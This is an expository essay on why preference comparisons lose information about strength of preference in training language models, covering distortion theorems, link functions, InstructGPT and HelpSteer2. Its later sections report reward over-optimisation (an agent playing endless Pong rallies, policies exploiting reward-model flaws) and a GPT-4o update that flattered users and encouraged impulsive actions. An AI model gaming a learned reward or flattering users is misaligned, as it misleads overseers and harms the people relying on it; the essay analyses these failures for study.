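A comparison shows which of two replies is better but not by how much. If a policy can choose its reply to each message independently, the learner only needs the order of the replies, because the best policy always sends the top one. Strength of preference matters when one setting of the policy determines the replies to many messages. Changing it may then improve some replies and make others worse, so the learner has to weigh the gains against the losses.

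### One choice for three messages

In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), two language models answer the same three messages. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two.

| Message | Better model | Size of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (medical) | A | 100 |
| Second | B | 0.2 |
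| Third | B | 0.2 |

A developer who could combine A's first reply with B's other two would need only the comparisons. But if the developer has to deploy either A or B, counting wins favours B, even though A's total is higher by 99.6. A majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones in the same way, but here all three judgements can come from one person.

Real training lies between these extremes. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began. Some of these increases may come from poor generalisation rather than a true conflict between messages.

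*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies policies whose average departure from the starting policy, across all messages, is limited, so a larger departure on one message leaves less for the rest. Suppose two equally common messages have two replies each, and the starting policy picks each reply with equal probability. The better reply leads by 1 for the first message and by 0.1 for the second. If departure is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, and its average may not exceed 0.167, the best policy sends the better reply 88% of the time for the first message and 55% for the second. A learner given only the order of the replies has no basis for treating the messages differently. Under the same limit, it would send the better reply 78% of the time for both, and its improvement over the starting policy would be a fifth smaller than the best policy's.

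### The missing exchange rate

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only the order of replies can pick the best model for every preference and every set of available models. In their proof, model A is better on one message and model B is better on another. One developer values A's advantage at 100 and B's at 0.2, while another developer values them the other way round. Both developers give the same answers when they compare replies, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both and is wrong for one.

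The paper also shows that two reward functions lead to the same preferences between policies exactly when one can be turned into the other by multiplying every reward by a single positive number and adding a constant for each message. The constants are harmless, as before, but multiplying the rewards for only one message by 1,000 can change which policy is preferred. Error-free comparisons would be the same either way, so the learner cannot use them to work out how large an improvement on one message is relative to an improvement on another.

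The theorem shows only that some mistakes are unavoidable, not how common or costly they are.

### Routing messages to skills

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi measure the loss in a simplified model of training. They assume that a language model learns a fixed set of m skills (which they call circuits) before any human feedback, and that training on feedback changes only which skill the model uses for each message. The model turns each message into an internal representation, then chooses a skill, possibly at random, based on that representation. It can't give every message its ideal skill, because there are far more possible messages than representations.

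Their Theorem 3.3 uses distortion, with messages in place of people. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is an objective on which the best routing earns at least a constant times √m as much reward as the routing the algorithm learns. This holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited comparisons, choose them as it goes, and always receive error-free answers.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose a model has 100 skills and can't tell any messages apart. The messages fall into ten equal groups, with skill 1 best for the first group, skill 2 for the second, and so on, and the remaining skills in a fixed order. However often the learner chooses to use each skill, at least one of the first ten, say skill 7, will get no more than 10% of the use.

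Now suppose messages in the seventh group are worth 1 with skill 7 and almost nothing with any other skill. All other messages are worth about 0.01 whichever skill the model uses, with tiny differences that preserve the order. The learner earns at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 per message. Always using skill 7 would earn 0.109, nearly six times as much.

For models that can distinguish some messages, the proof assigns messages to groups at random and shows that, for some assignment, no routing the model could learn separates the groups well. The objective is designed to be difficult, since the model can't detect which messages are valuable and their rewards are chosen after the learner's behavior is known. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that ordinary objectives cause losses of this size.

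### Compromise skills and backtracking

Zhao and colleagues also describe a milder failure that seems more likely in practice. In one version of their example, a model has to use the same skill for three messages.

| Message | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

Skill C has the highest total but isn't the best skill for any message. It loses to A on two out of three messages, and a reward model fitted to the comparisons ranks A first because A has the highest Borda count.

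They argue that backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its earlier steps, is a compromise skill like C. In an analysis of ten questions, most of the backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 corrected no error, so a direct answer often looks better on a single question. But a model that can't predict when it will make a mistake may still do best by backtracking often.

To test whether comparisons penalise backtracking, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 50 questions from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks ten times each (an appendix gives 50 questions from each benchmark). They kept only correct answers and paired one that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro then compared the answers in each pair, using either the instructions written for InstructGPT's raters or a short request to pick the better answer. The table shows how often it chose the direct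 answer.

| Answers compared | Instructions | MATH | LiveBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | InstructGPT's | 78% | 52% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Short | 94% | 70% |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | InstructGPT's | 72% | 56% |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | Short | 78% | 70% |

The preference for direct answers is clear on MATH and weaker on LiveBench, where some of the gaps could be due to chance. No people took part, and nobody trained a model on these choices to see whether it got worse. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test also leaves out the cases where backtracking is most useful.

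Including those cases reduces the effect but need not remove it. Suppose backtracking gives a correct answer 80% of the time and answering directly does so 60% of the time, independently. A rater always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, picks at random between two wrong ones, and prefers the backtracking answer in 22% of pairs where both are correct, as on MATH with InstructGPT's instructions. Backtracking then wins

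0.48 × 0.22 + 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.47

of all comparisons. It narrowly loses, although it is right 20 percentage points more often. If its advantage in accuracy were somewhat larger, it would win.

### Adding ratings to a ranking

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one reply is much better, which suits tasks where an answer either succeeds or fails. They also suggest collecting some ratings alongside the comparisons, and cite a result about elections. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) shows that a number of ratings that grows only like log² m is enough to limit distortion to a constant.

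In the setting of Zhao and colleagues, a message takes the place of a voter and a skill takes the place of a candidate. The method starts with a complete ranking of the skills for each message and then works as follows:

1. Ask for a rating of the top skill.
2. Choose k thresholds, each a fraction of that rating. For each threshold, find how far down the ranking the skills still reach it, by repeatedly rating the skill in the middle of the remaining range.
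3. Give each skill the value of the highest threshold it reaches, or zero if it reaches none. The top skill keeps its own rating.
4. Add up these values over all messages and choose the skill with the highest total.

With m skills and k thresholds, the distortion is at most 2 · m^(1/(k+1)), and each message needs about k · log₂ m ratings. For 100 skills, one threshold requires about eight ratings per message and guarantees a distortion of at most 20. Seven thresholds lower this bound to 3.6 but require about 50 ratings, half as many as rating every skill. The saving is much greater with a million skills, where 20 thresholds require about 400 ratings and guarantee a distortion of at most 3.9.

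The proof also works for routing, provided the model is allowed to send every message to the same skill. But the developer needs log² m ratings for every message, in addition to a full ranking, so the number of ratings is small only relative to m. The ratings can be imprecise, since Amanatidis and colleagues show that if each is within a constant factor of the truth, the guarantee gets worse only by a constant factor. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that any deterministic method needs at least on the order of log m ratings per voter to keep distortion constant, so a better method could reduce the number of ratings by at most one logarithmic factor.

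### Asking what an improvement is worth

All of these ratings have to use the same scale for every message. Whitfill and Slocum suggest using money as the scale. They showed raters two responses and asked for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. A learner can then fit rewards so that the difference in reward between two responses is as close as possible to the stated amount.

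If the amounts are accurate and cover every pair of responses to every message, this method always finds the best available policy. The proof assumes that a policy's value is a sum over messages and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater.

The dataset has more than 25,000 judgements from five raters, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative. The raters reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than a comparison alone. By that estimate, they could make at most 27,500 comparisons in the time needed to state 25,000 amounts.

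Several raters judged a small shared set and agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, to put everyone on a similar scale. This removes any real difference in how strongly two people feel overall, but it keeps the differences between messages, which a developer with a single objective needs.

### Predicting the stated amounts

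To check whether the amounts contained useful information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them and used direct preference optimisation to train another on comparisons. They compared each model's implied reward differences with the stated amounts for held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts.

This result shows that the raters' amounts were at least partly predictable, because a model trained on pure noise would have no such advantage. But it isn't a fair test of amounts against comparisons, because only one of the models was trained to predict the quantity being tested. Squared error also depends on scale. If the comparison model's differences were exactly twice the stated amounts for every pair, the relative strengths would all be correct, yet the model would have the same error as one that always predicted zero. Whitfill and Slocum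 rescaled the amounts to match the spread expected under the Bradley–Terry model, but this may not match the spread of the trained comparison model's predictions. A fairer test would first multiply each model's predictions by the constant that fits best, or measure only whether they rank the pairs correctly by strength.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong because it implies that the amounts by which people prefer one response to another follow a logistic distribution, while the real amounts cluster more tightly around the centre and have thinner tails. But the logistic function in that model describes how choices vary for *one* pair of responses, and does not restrict how reward differences vary from one pair to another.

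### Choosing better policies

One of the paper's experiments directly tested how well each method chooses a policy, which is what a developer cares about. The two candidate models differed on only three messages, so raters could say which whole model they preferred. Learning from strength of preference selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, and learning from comparisons alone did so in 83%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, using strength of preference picked a model that the rater liked at least as much as the alternative in 92% of cases, compared with 33% for comparisons alone. Strength of preference therefore improved the choice, but comparisons alone were usually enough.

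A second experiment replaced the raters with a reward model and measured success by that model's scores. Training on the difference between two responses' scores gave a 50% higher average score than training only on which response scored higher. After 2,000 steps, it was already ahead of where the other method was after more than 14,000. This setting strongly favours training on differences, because the differences had no error and the comparisons had no noise from which a learner could infer how much better one response was.

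The third experiment used the real amounts to train a chatbot.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured the response that raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

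The pattern fits the theory, because training on amounts lowered accuracy on style and raised it somewhat on substance. But both models were close to chance overall, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for departing from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 65% of the time, and with a stronger one both models did so 34% of the time.

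### Strength from disagreement

The impossibility theorem applies to comparisons without errors. When raters are inconsistent, the share who choose each reply can show how large the gap in reward is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a general result for tasks with many steps and a known logistic model of choice. If the learner knows the probability of every choice between two sequences of states, it can work out the total reward of each sequence up to a constant. That is enough to find the best policy, though not necessarily the reward of each step. A contextual bandit has only one step, so the total is the reward itself. Each message has its own unknown constant, but the gaps between replies are all on the same scale, so they can be compared across messages.

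The result depends on raters responding to *differences* in reward. Zhao and colleagues consider raters who respond to ratios, choosing a reply worth u over one worth v with probability u/(u + v). A reply worth 1 then beats one worth 0.01 in 99% of comparisons, and a reply worth 0.001 beats one worth 0.00001 equally often, even though the difference in reward is 1,000 times larger in the first pair.

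This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the reward in place of the reward. The constant for each message was harmless when added to the reward, but adding it to the logarithm scales the reward and so changes how much that message matters.

In Theorem 3.4, Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion can then be of order m. For example, suppose there are 100 skills, and the messages, which the model can't tell apart, fall into 100 equal groups, each with a different best skill. The learner uses at least one skill no more than 1% of the time. If only that skill's group has much at stake, the learner earns about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per message, while the best policy earns 0.01. This loss arises only because the stakes differ between messages. If the rewards for each message added up to 1, their ratios would determine them, and the learner could find the best policy.

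### One label per pair

Preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two replies. As Whitfill and Slocum object, a single choice can't show how often people would make it, but a reward model can combine similar pairs. If 1,000 medical questions each have one accurate and one inaccurate reply, and the reward gap is always the same, the share of raters who choose the accurate reply reveals the gap.

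Combining pairs gives the wrong average gap if the gaps differ in ways the reward model can't distinguish. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better reply wins 50% of comparisons in the first half and 99.8% in the second, or about 75% overall. A single gap fitted to all the pairs is about 1.1, although the average gap is 3. The learner would give these messages too little weight compared with messages whose replies all differ by a gap of 2.

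### Choices that are nearly certain

Large gaps are difficult to measure even with many comparisons of the same pair, because the worse reply almost never wins.

| Reward gap | Comparisons per win for the worse reply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 149 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10^43 |

If the better reply wins all 1,000 comparisons, the learner can be 95% confident that the gap is at least 5.8, but it can't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100. Sometimes the lower bound is enough. In the example with three messages, a gap of at least 5.8 on the medical question outweighs two gaps of 0.2.

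Win rates don't show how much better a response is when small improvements also win nearly every time. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over an otherwise identical one with it. Almost everyone would also choose accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would give both improvements about the same value, so two corrected spelling mistakes would outweigh one corrected medical error. More comparisons can't solve this, because people choose consistently when a difference is easy to see, whether or not it matters.

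### An unknown link function

To convert win rates into strengths, the learner also needs the link function. Wang, Liu and Jin's impossibility result for unknown links holds even with only two candidates. The table below shows how this can happen when a developer must choose one of two policies for three equally common messages. It gives the reward gaps implied by the same win rates under a logistic link and under a linear one, where a gap of g gives a win rate of (1 + g)/2.

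| Message | Winner | Win rate | Gap, logistic link | Gap, linear link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Policy A | 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| Second | Policy B | 72% | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Third | Policy B | 72% | 0.94 | 0.44 |

With the logistic link, policy A's lead of 2.20 is larger than B's combined lead of 1.89, but with the linear link, B's combined lead is larger, at 0.88 to A's 0.80. Even unlimited comparisons of these replies would not settle which policy is better.

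A third reply to one of the messages can help. Suppose reply X beats reply Y in 72% of comparisons, and Y beats reply Z in 72%. The gap between X and Z must be the sum of the other two gaps, so X should beat Z 87% of the time with the logistic link and 94% with the linear link. Comparing X with Z therefore shows which link is right.

Kallus turns this idea into a general method that learns the policy and the link function together. In the simplest version, the learner finds the increasing link function that best explains the comparisons for each candidate policy, then chooses the policy with the best fit. With enough data, the result approaches the best policy under three main conditions. The candidates must include the best policy, the comparisons must cover a rich enough variety of gaps, and the same link function must apply to every message and pair. The third condition fails in the spelling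 example, where a small gap and a very large one lead to the same nearly unanimous choice.

### Comparing batches of replies

Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the link function at all. Their method has raters compare the output of two *policies*, and it repeats four steps:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Draw N pairs of batches, where each pair has D outputs from the current policy and D from the changed one.
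3. Ask a rater which batch in each pair is better on average.
4. If the changed policy wins most of the votes, move the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, move them in the opposite direction.

The learner does not need a measure of how much better one reply is than another, because the rater weighs the replies in each batch against one another. In the example with three messages, a rater who sees all of model A's replies next to all of model B's can decide that the medical error matters more than the style.

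Zhang and Ying assume that the link function is smooth, symmetric and increasing, and that the policy's expected reward changes smoothly with its parameters. For a one-step problem, they prove that the average slope of the expected reward at the policies the method visits is at most of the order of

√d · (1/√T + 1/(√σ₀ · N^(1/4)) + 1/D^(1/4))

where d is the number of parameters, T is the number of repetitions, and σ₀ is the slope of the link function at zero. A slope near zero means that small changes no longer improve the policy much, but a very different policy could still be better. The last term doesn't shrink with more repetitions or more votes, only with larger batches, and halving it requires batches 16 times as large.

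Comparing small batches of outcomes can lead the learner to favor the worse policy. In an example from the paper, one policy always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. Its expected reward is 1 + ε, so it is the better policy. But a rater who sees one outcome from each and picks the higher will prefer it with probability only 0.2 + 0.8ε. For ε = 0.3, that is 44%, so collecting more votes makes the learner more likely to choose the worse policy. If the rater compares the averages of 100 outcomes instead, the better policy wins about 96% of the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

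In their experiments with simulated robots, each batch had one output, and programs with access to the true reward served as the raters. The next table compares the method with ZPG, the same researchers' earlier method, which assumes a logistic link.

| Task | Raters' link | Return, Sign-SZPO | Return, ZPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Logistic | 1,589 | 1,734 |
| HalfCheetah | Linear | 1,542 | 1,346 |
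| Hopper | Logistic | 3,055 | 3,079 |
| Hopper | Linear | 3,006 | 2,831 |

ZPG did slightly better when its assumption was correct and worse when it wasn't. Zhang and Ying explain that single outputs were enough because these tasks involve little chance, so one attempt is a fairly good measure of a policy's quality. One reply from an assistant is a much weaker measure, because the stakes vary widely between messages.

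## How the theory fits the training of large language models

Learning from comparisons was applied to simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language models. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach machines behaviour that people can recognise but can't write a reward function for, such as a backflip. They asked people for comparisons instead of scores mainly because the comparisons were more consistent. They observed this in practice, but their only controlled test of comparisons against scores used a program in place of a human rater.

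The method needed little human work. With 700 comparisons per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25. Most of the saving came from the reward model, which scored the behaviour that people never looked at, more than 99% of the total. A reward model fitted to people's ratings instead of their comparisons could have saved as much labour.

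Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. The result was InstructGPT, which they trained in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the rankings.
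3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The third step is a contextual bandit in the strict sense, with one prompt, one reply and one reward. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The labellers also scored replies from 1 to 7, but only to evaluate the models, and nobody trained a version of InstructGPT on such scores for comparison.

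### Free text and few labels

Ji and colleagues give every context–action pair its own unknown reward, whereas a reward model computes the reward from the text. The theorem for linear rewards is closer to practice, but it doesn't explain why so few labels are enough. Wang and colleagues, who made the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, trained a reward model on 6,766 comparisons. The model is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with an added linear layer that has 8,192 inputs. With d = 8,192 and n = 6,766, the factor √(d/n) is about 1.1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound therefore exceeds the largest possible loss even before the coverage and curvature factors increase it. Yet the model scored 91.5 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

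The theorem treats all 8,192 directions as equally unknown before the first comparison, but a trained language model already encodes a lot of information about good replies. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0 on the same benchmark when prompted to pick the better response, without any of this training. Guessing would score about 50, so most of the reward model's ability may have come from the base model. The theorem also holds the features fixed, but training can change them.

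### Many pairs from one ranking

A ranking of four replies contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model dataset produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The theorems are stated in terms of independent comparisons, but comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. A ranking of nine replies has 362,880 possible outcomes. It therefore holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 separate yes-or-no answers could.

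When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each reply could appear in as many as eight separate updates. Processing all pairs from a ranking together fixed the overfitting and saved computation, but the pairs are still statistically dependent. If a ranking of nine replies were worth only one independent comparison, counting it as 36 would make an error bound that shrinks like 1/√n six times too small. A real ranking is worth somewhere between one and 36 independent comparisons, so the bound is off by a smaller factor.

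The labels also came from few people. If 40 contractors shared the prompts equally, each ranked replies to about 800 of them. That is plenty for learning one contractor's taste, but a developer who wants to learn the average taste of a population has a sample of only 40 people. To check how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained a reward model on four. It predicted the choices of people in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that tastes were similar, at least among contractors who had passed the same screening test.

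### What agreement rates reveal about the preference model

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, if a reply wins with probability p, two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% could mean that the better reply wins about 84% of the time in every pair, or that raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. A reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single labeller 84% of the time in the first case and 72.6% in the second. So the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the reward model's actual accuracy of 72.4% was close to the best possible or more than 11 points below it.

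Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the Bradley–Terry model's prediction that larger gaps between responses produce more consistent choices. But participants failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which large gaps make choices nearly certain.

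Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option is, which changes the probability of a win to

0.05 + 0.9 · Λ(reward difference).

In this model, no option can win more than 95% of the time. The change matters most when one option usually wins. For example, a 94% win rate implies a reward gap of 2.75 in the ordinary model and about 4.5 in this one.

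Developers also alter the data before fitting the model. Each HelpSteer2 task usually had three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers, then removed the 10% of tasks where even these three answers differed widely and the 22% where they averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, from 0.489 to 0.878.

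Filtering out widely disputed tasks and some annotations improved the best reward model. Its RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers put the disputed tasks back, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this filtering should hurt, because disagreement is evidence that two replies are close. Perhaps much of the disagreement was carelessness, or perhaps the benchmark measures only whether the better reply scores higher, not whether the gap between the scores is right. The gap also matters for a policy that has to weigh gains on one message against losses on another.

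### Over-optimising a learned reward

InstructGPT's comparisons were mostly of replies from the model before reinforcement learning. As training changes the policy, its replies become less like the ones people judged, and the reward model's errors on them can be large. Maximising the learned reward pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model overrates. The learned reward can then keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called *over-optimisation*.

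Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people could judge the strange behaviour once it appeared.

A small calculation shows how the decline begins. Suppose an assistant writes n replies and sends the one with the highest learned reward. For ordinary replies, true quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its correlation with the learned reward is 0.5. One reply in 1,000 scores higher than any ordinary reply because of a flaw in the reward model, but its true quality is −3.

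| Replies to choose from | Chance of sending a flawed reply | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.91 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.30 |

Using a reward model to choose among more replies improves the chosen reply at first, then makes it worse. A developer who tests the reward model on a few hundred random replies would probably see none of the flawed replies that it overrates. Pessimism guards against this failure, in which a rarely judged action looks good by mistake.

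As a safeguard, Ouyang and colleagues penalised the model for departing from its starting version, using a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. The pessimism in the theorems instead penalises replies about which the comparisons provide little information. The divergence penalty depends only on how likely the starting model was to write a reply, so it discourages an unusual reply even if people have judged hundreds like it, and does nothing about a common type of reply that nobody has judged.

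The penalty can also be weak. In their most successful run, Wang and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.01. If the trained model always sent a reply that the starting model wrote once in 1,000 times, the penalty would be 0.01 × ln(1,000), or about 0.07. Their reward model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so if training used the scores unscaled, almost any error in the reward would outweigh the penalty.

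Choosing the best of a few replies can gain little when the scores are poor. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the top-scored reply gained only 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four replies from the same model, a judge with a correlation of 0.70 gained only 2%. These tests involved no training, so they don't measure how much harm further optimisation would do.

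### The choice of optimiser

The offline theorems assume that the learner finds the exact policy its rule specifies. In practice, a developer takes a limited number of noisy training steps and keeps the version that does best on a validation test. For example, Wang and colleagues ran the first round of PPO to step 57 and kept the policy from step 26.

They also trained the same language model with several algorithms. PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, used the same reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need a reward model. Both benchmarks in the table measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's replies to those of a fixed opponent, and AlpacaEval corrects for the length of the replies.

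| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, comparisons computed from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO, direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Switching the optimiser from PPO to REINFORCE raised the Arena Hard score by 26 points, while changing the feedback moved it by 5. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse because it relies on a second network to estimate how well the policy is doing, which can add bias and instability. Part of the gap may be due to length, since REINFORCE's replies averaged 2,200 characters and PPO's about 1,840. Bounds on the number of labels cannot explain such a gap, because both algorithms started with the same reward model.

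A more accurate reward model doesn't reliably produce a better policy either. Metz and colleagues trained simulated robots on six kinds of artificial feedback and found only a weak relationship between the accuracy of the learned reward and the robot's performance. On one task, a humanoid robot came close to expert performance with a learned reward that had little correlation with the true one. The theorems don't rule this out, because they guarantee a good policy when the reward error is small enough but don't say that a large error must produce a bad one. On another task, a four-legged robot did poorly with an accurate learned reward. The optimiser probably wasn't the cause, because training on the true reward did much better in that environment. The errors left in the learned reward may have mattered more than its overall accuracy suggests.

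### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

In the HelpSteer2 test, ratings did slightly better overall than plain comparisons, but the result varied by type of question.

| RewardBench category | Trained on ratings | Plain comparisons | Comparisons weighted by strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Difficult chat | 84.2 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 90.5 | 93.2 |
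| Reasoning | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.0 |

Plain comparisons did better on mathematics and code but worse on safety and on telling good replies from great ones. I would not read much into gaps of a point or two, because Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates and saved versions for each entry, then reported whichever scored highest overall on this same benchmark.

How training used preference strength mattered as much as whether it used ratings. One method required the learned gap between the two responses in a pair to exceed a margin that depended on the stated strength, and scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength. Multiplying the training loss by the strength raised the score to 92.7. The margin method penalises a model for ranking a pair correctly but by too small a gap, which can push it away from correct answers.

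Direct comparisons also contained information that the ratings lacked. Further training on them raised the ratings model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, while further training on comparisons computed from the ratings gave 92.9. The data-processing argument predicts that computed comparisons will not help, because they add no information to the ratings. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of the comparison model's rewards, which caused very large errors when training on the 0-to-4 ratings began.

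Comparisons suit a developer who only needs to rank replies better than one who needs an absolute standard. With a model trained on ratings, the developer can discard every reply that scores below 3, for example. With the model trained on comparisons, a score of −15 was as likely to belong to the better response as to the worse one. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with the unknown offset by shifting all rewards so that the contractors' own replies averaged zero, which sets one constant for the whole dataset but not a separate one for each message.

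### Scoring one reply or judging two

Tests with AI judges show more clearly how the two formats differ. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, once by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two.

| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Comparing | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

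The judge used only about 20 different scores, so most pairs tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference favored one response. When comparing the responses in these pairs, the judge chose one 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference, which was a stored score from an earlier evaluation pipeline. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its scores hid, much as a human rater can on a coarse scale.

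*Pairwise or Pointwise?* found a drawback to the same reluctance to call ties. In one test, both responses followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. The four open models used as judges scored the two responses equally in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. In a second test, the researchers rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the verdicts based on scores. Some reversals may have been justified, because nobody checked whether the rewriting had also improved the responses.

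A judge that always picks a winner is useful when one response is better, but harmful when the responses differ only in style, which may happen more often as models improve. Comparing also takes more work when there are several candidates, since four responses need four scores but six pairwise comparisons. In Landesberg's tests with a fixed budget, comparing every pair of four responses did worse than scoring them.

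There is less evidence from people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality instead of text. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. Average scores ranged from 2.30 for the strictest rater to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of each rater's scores at the top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons partly remove these differences in offset and slope.

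*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides data for a better test on text, with 25 ratings of each of 750 replies to open-ended prompts and 12,500 pairwise judgements. If the ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of one grade, their average has a standard error of about 0.2 grades. That might be precise enough to check whether the same difference in average rating leads to the same win rate at the top and the bottom of the scale, as the biased Bradley–Terry model requires.

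### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the central part of OpenAI's explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but it thought that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal".

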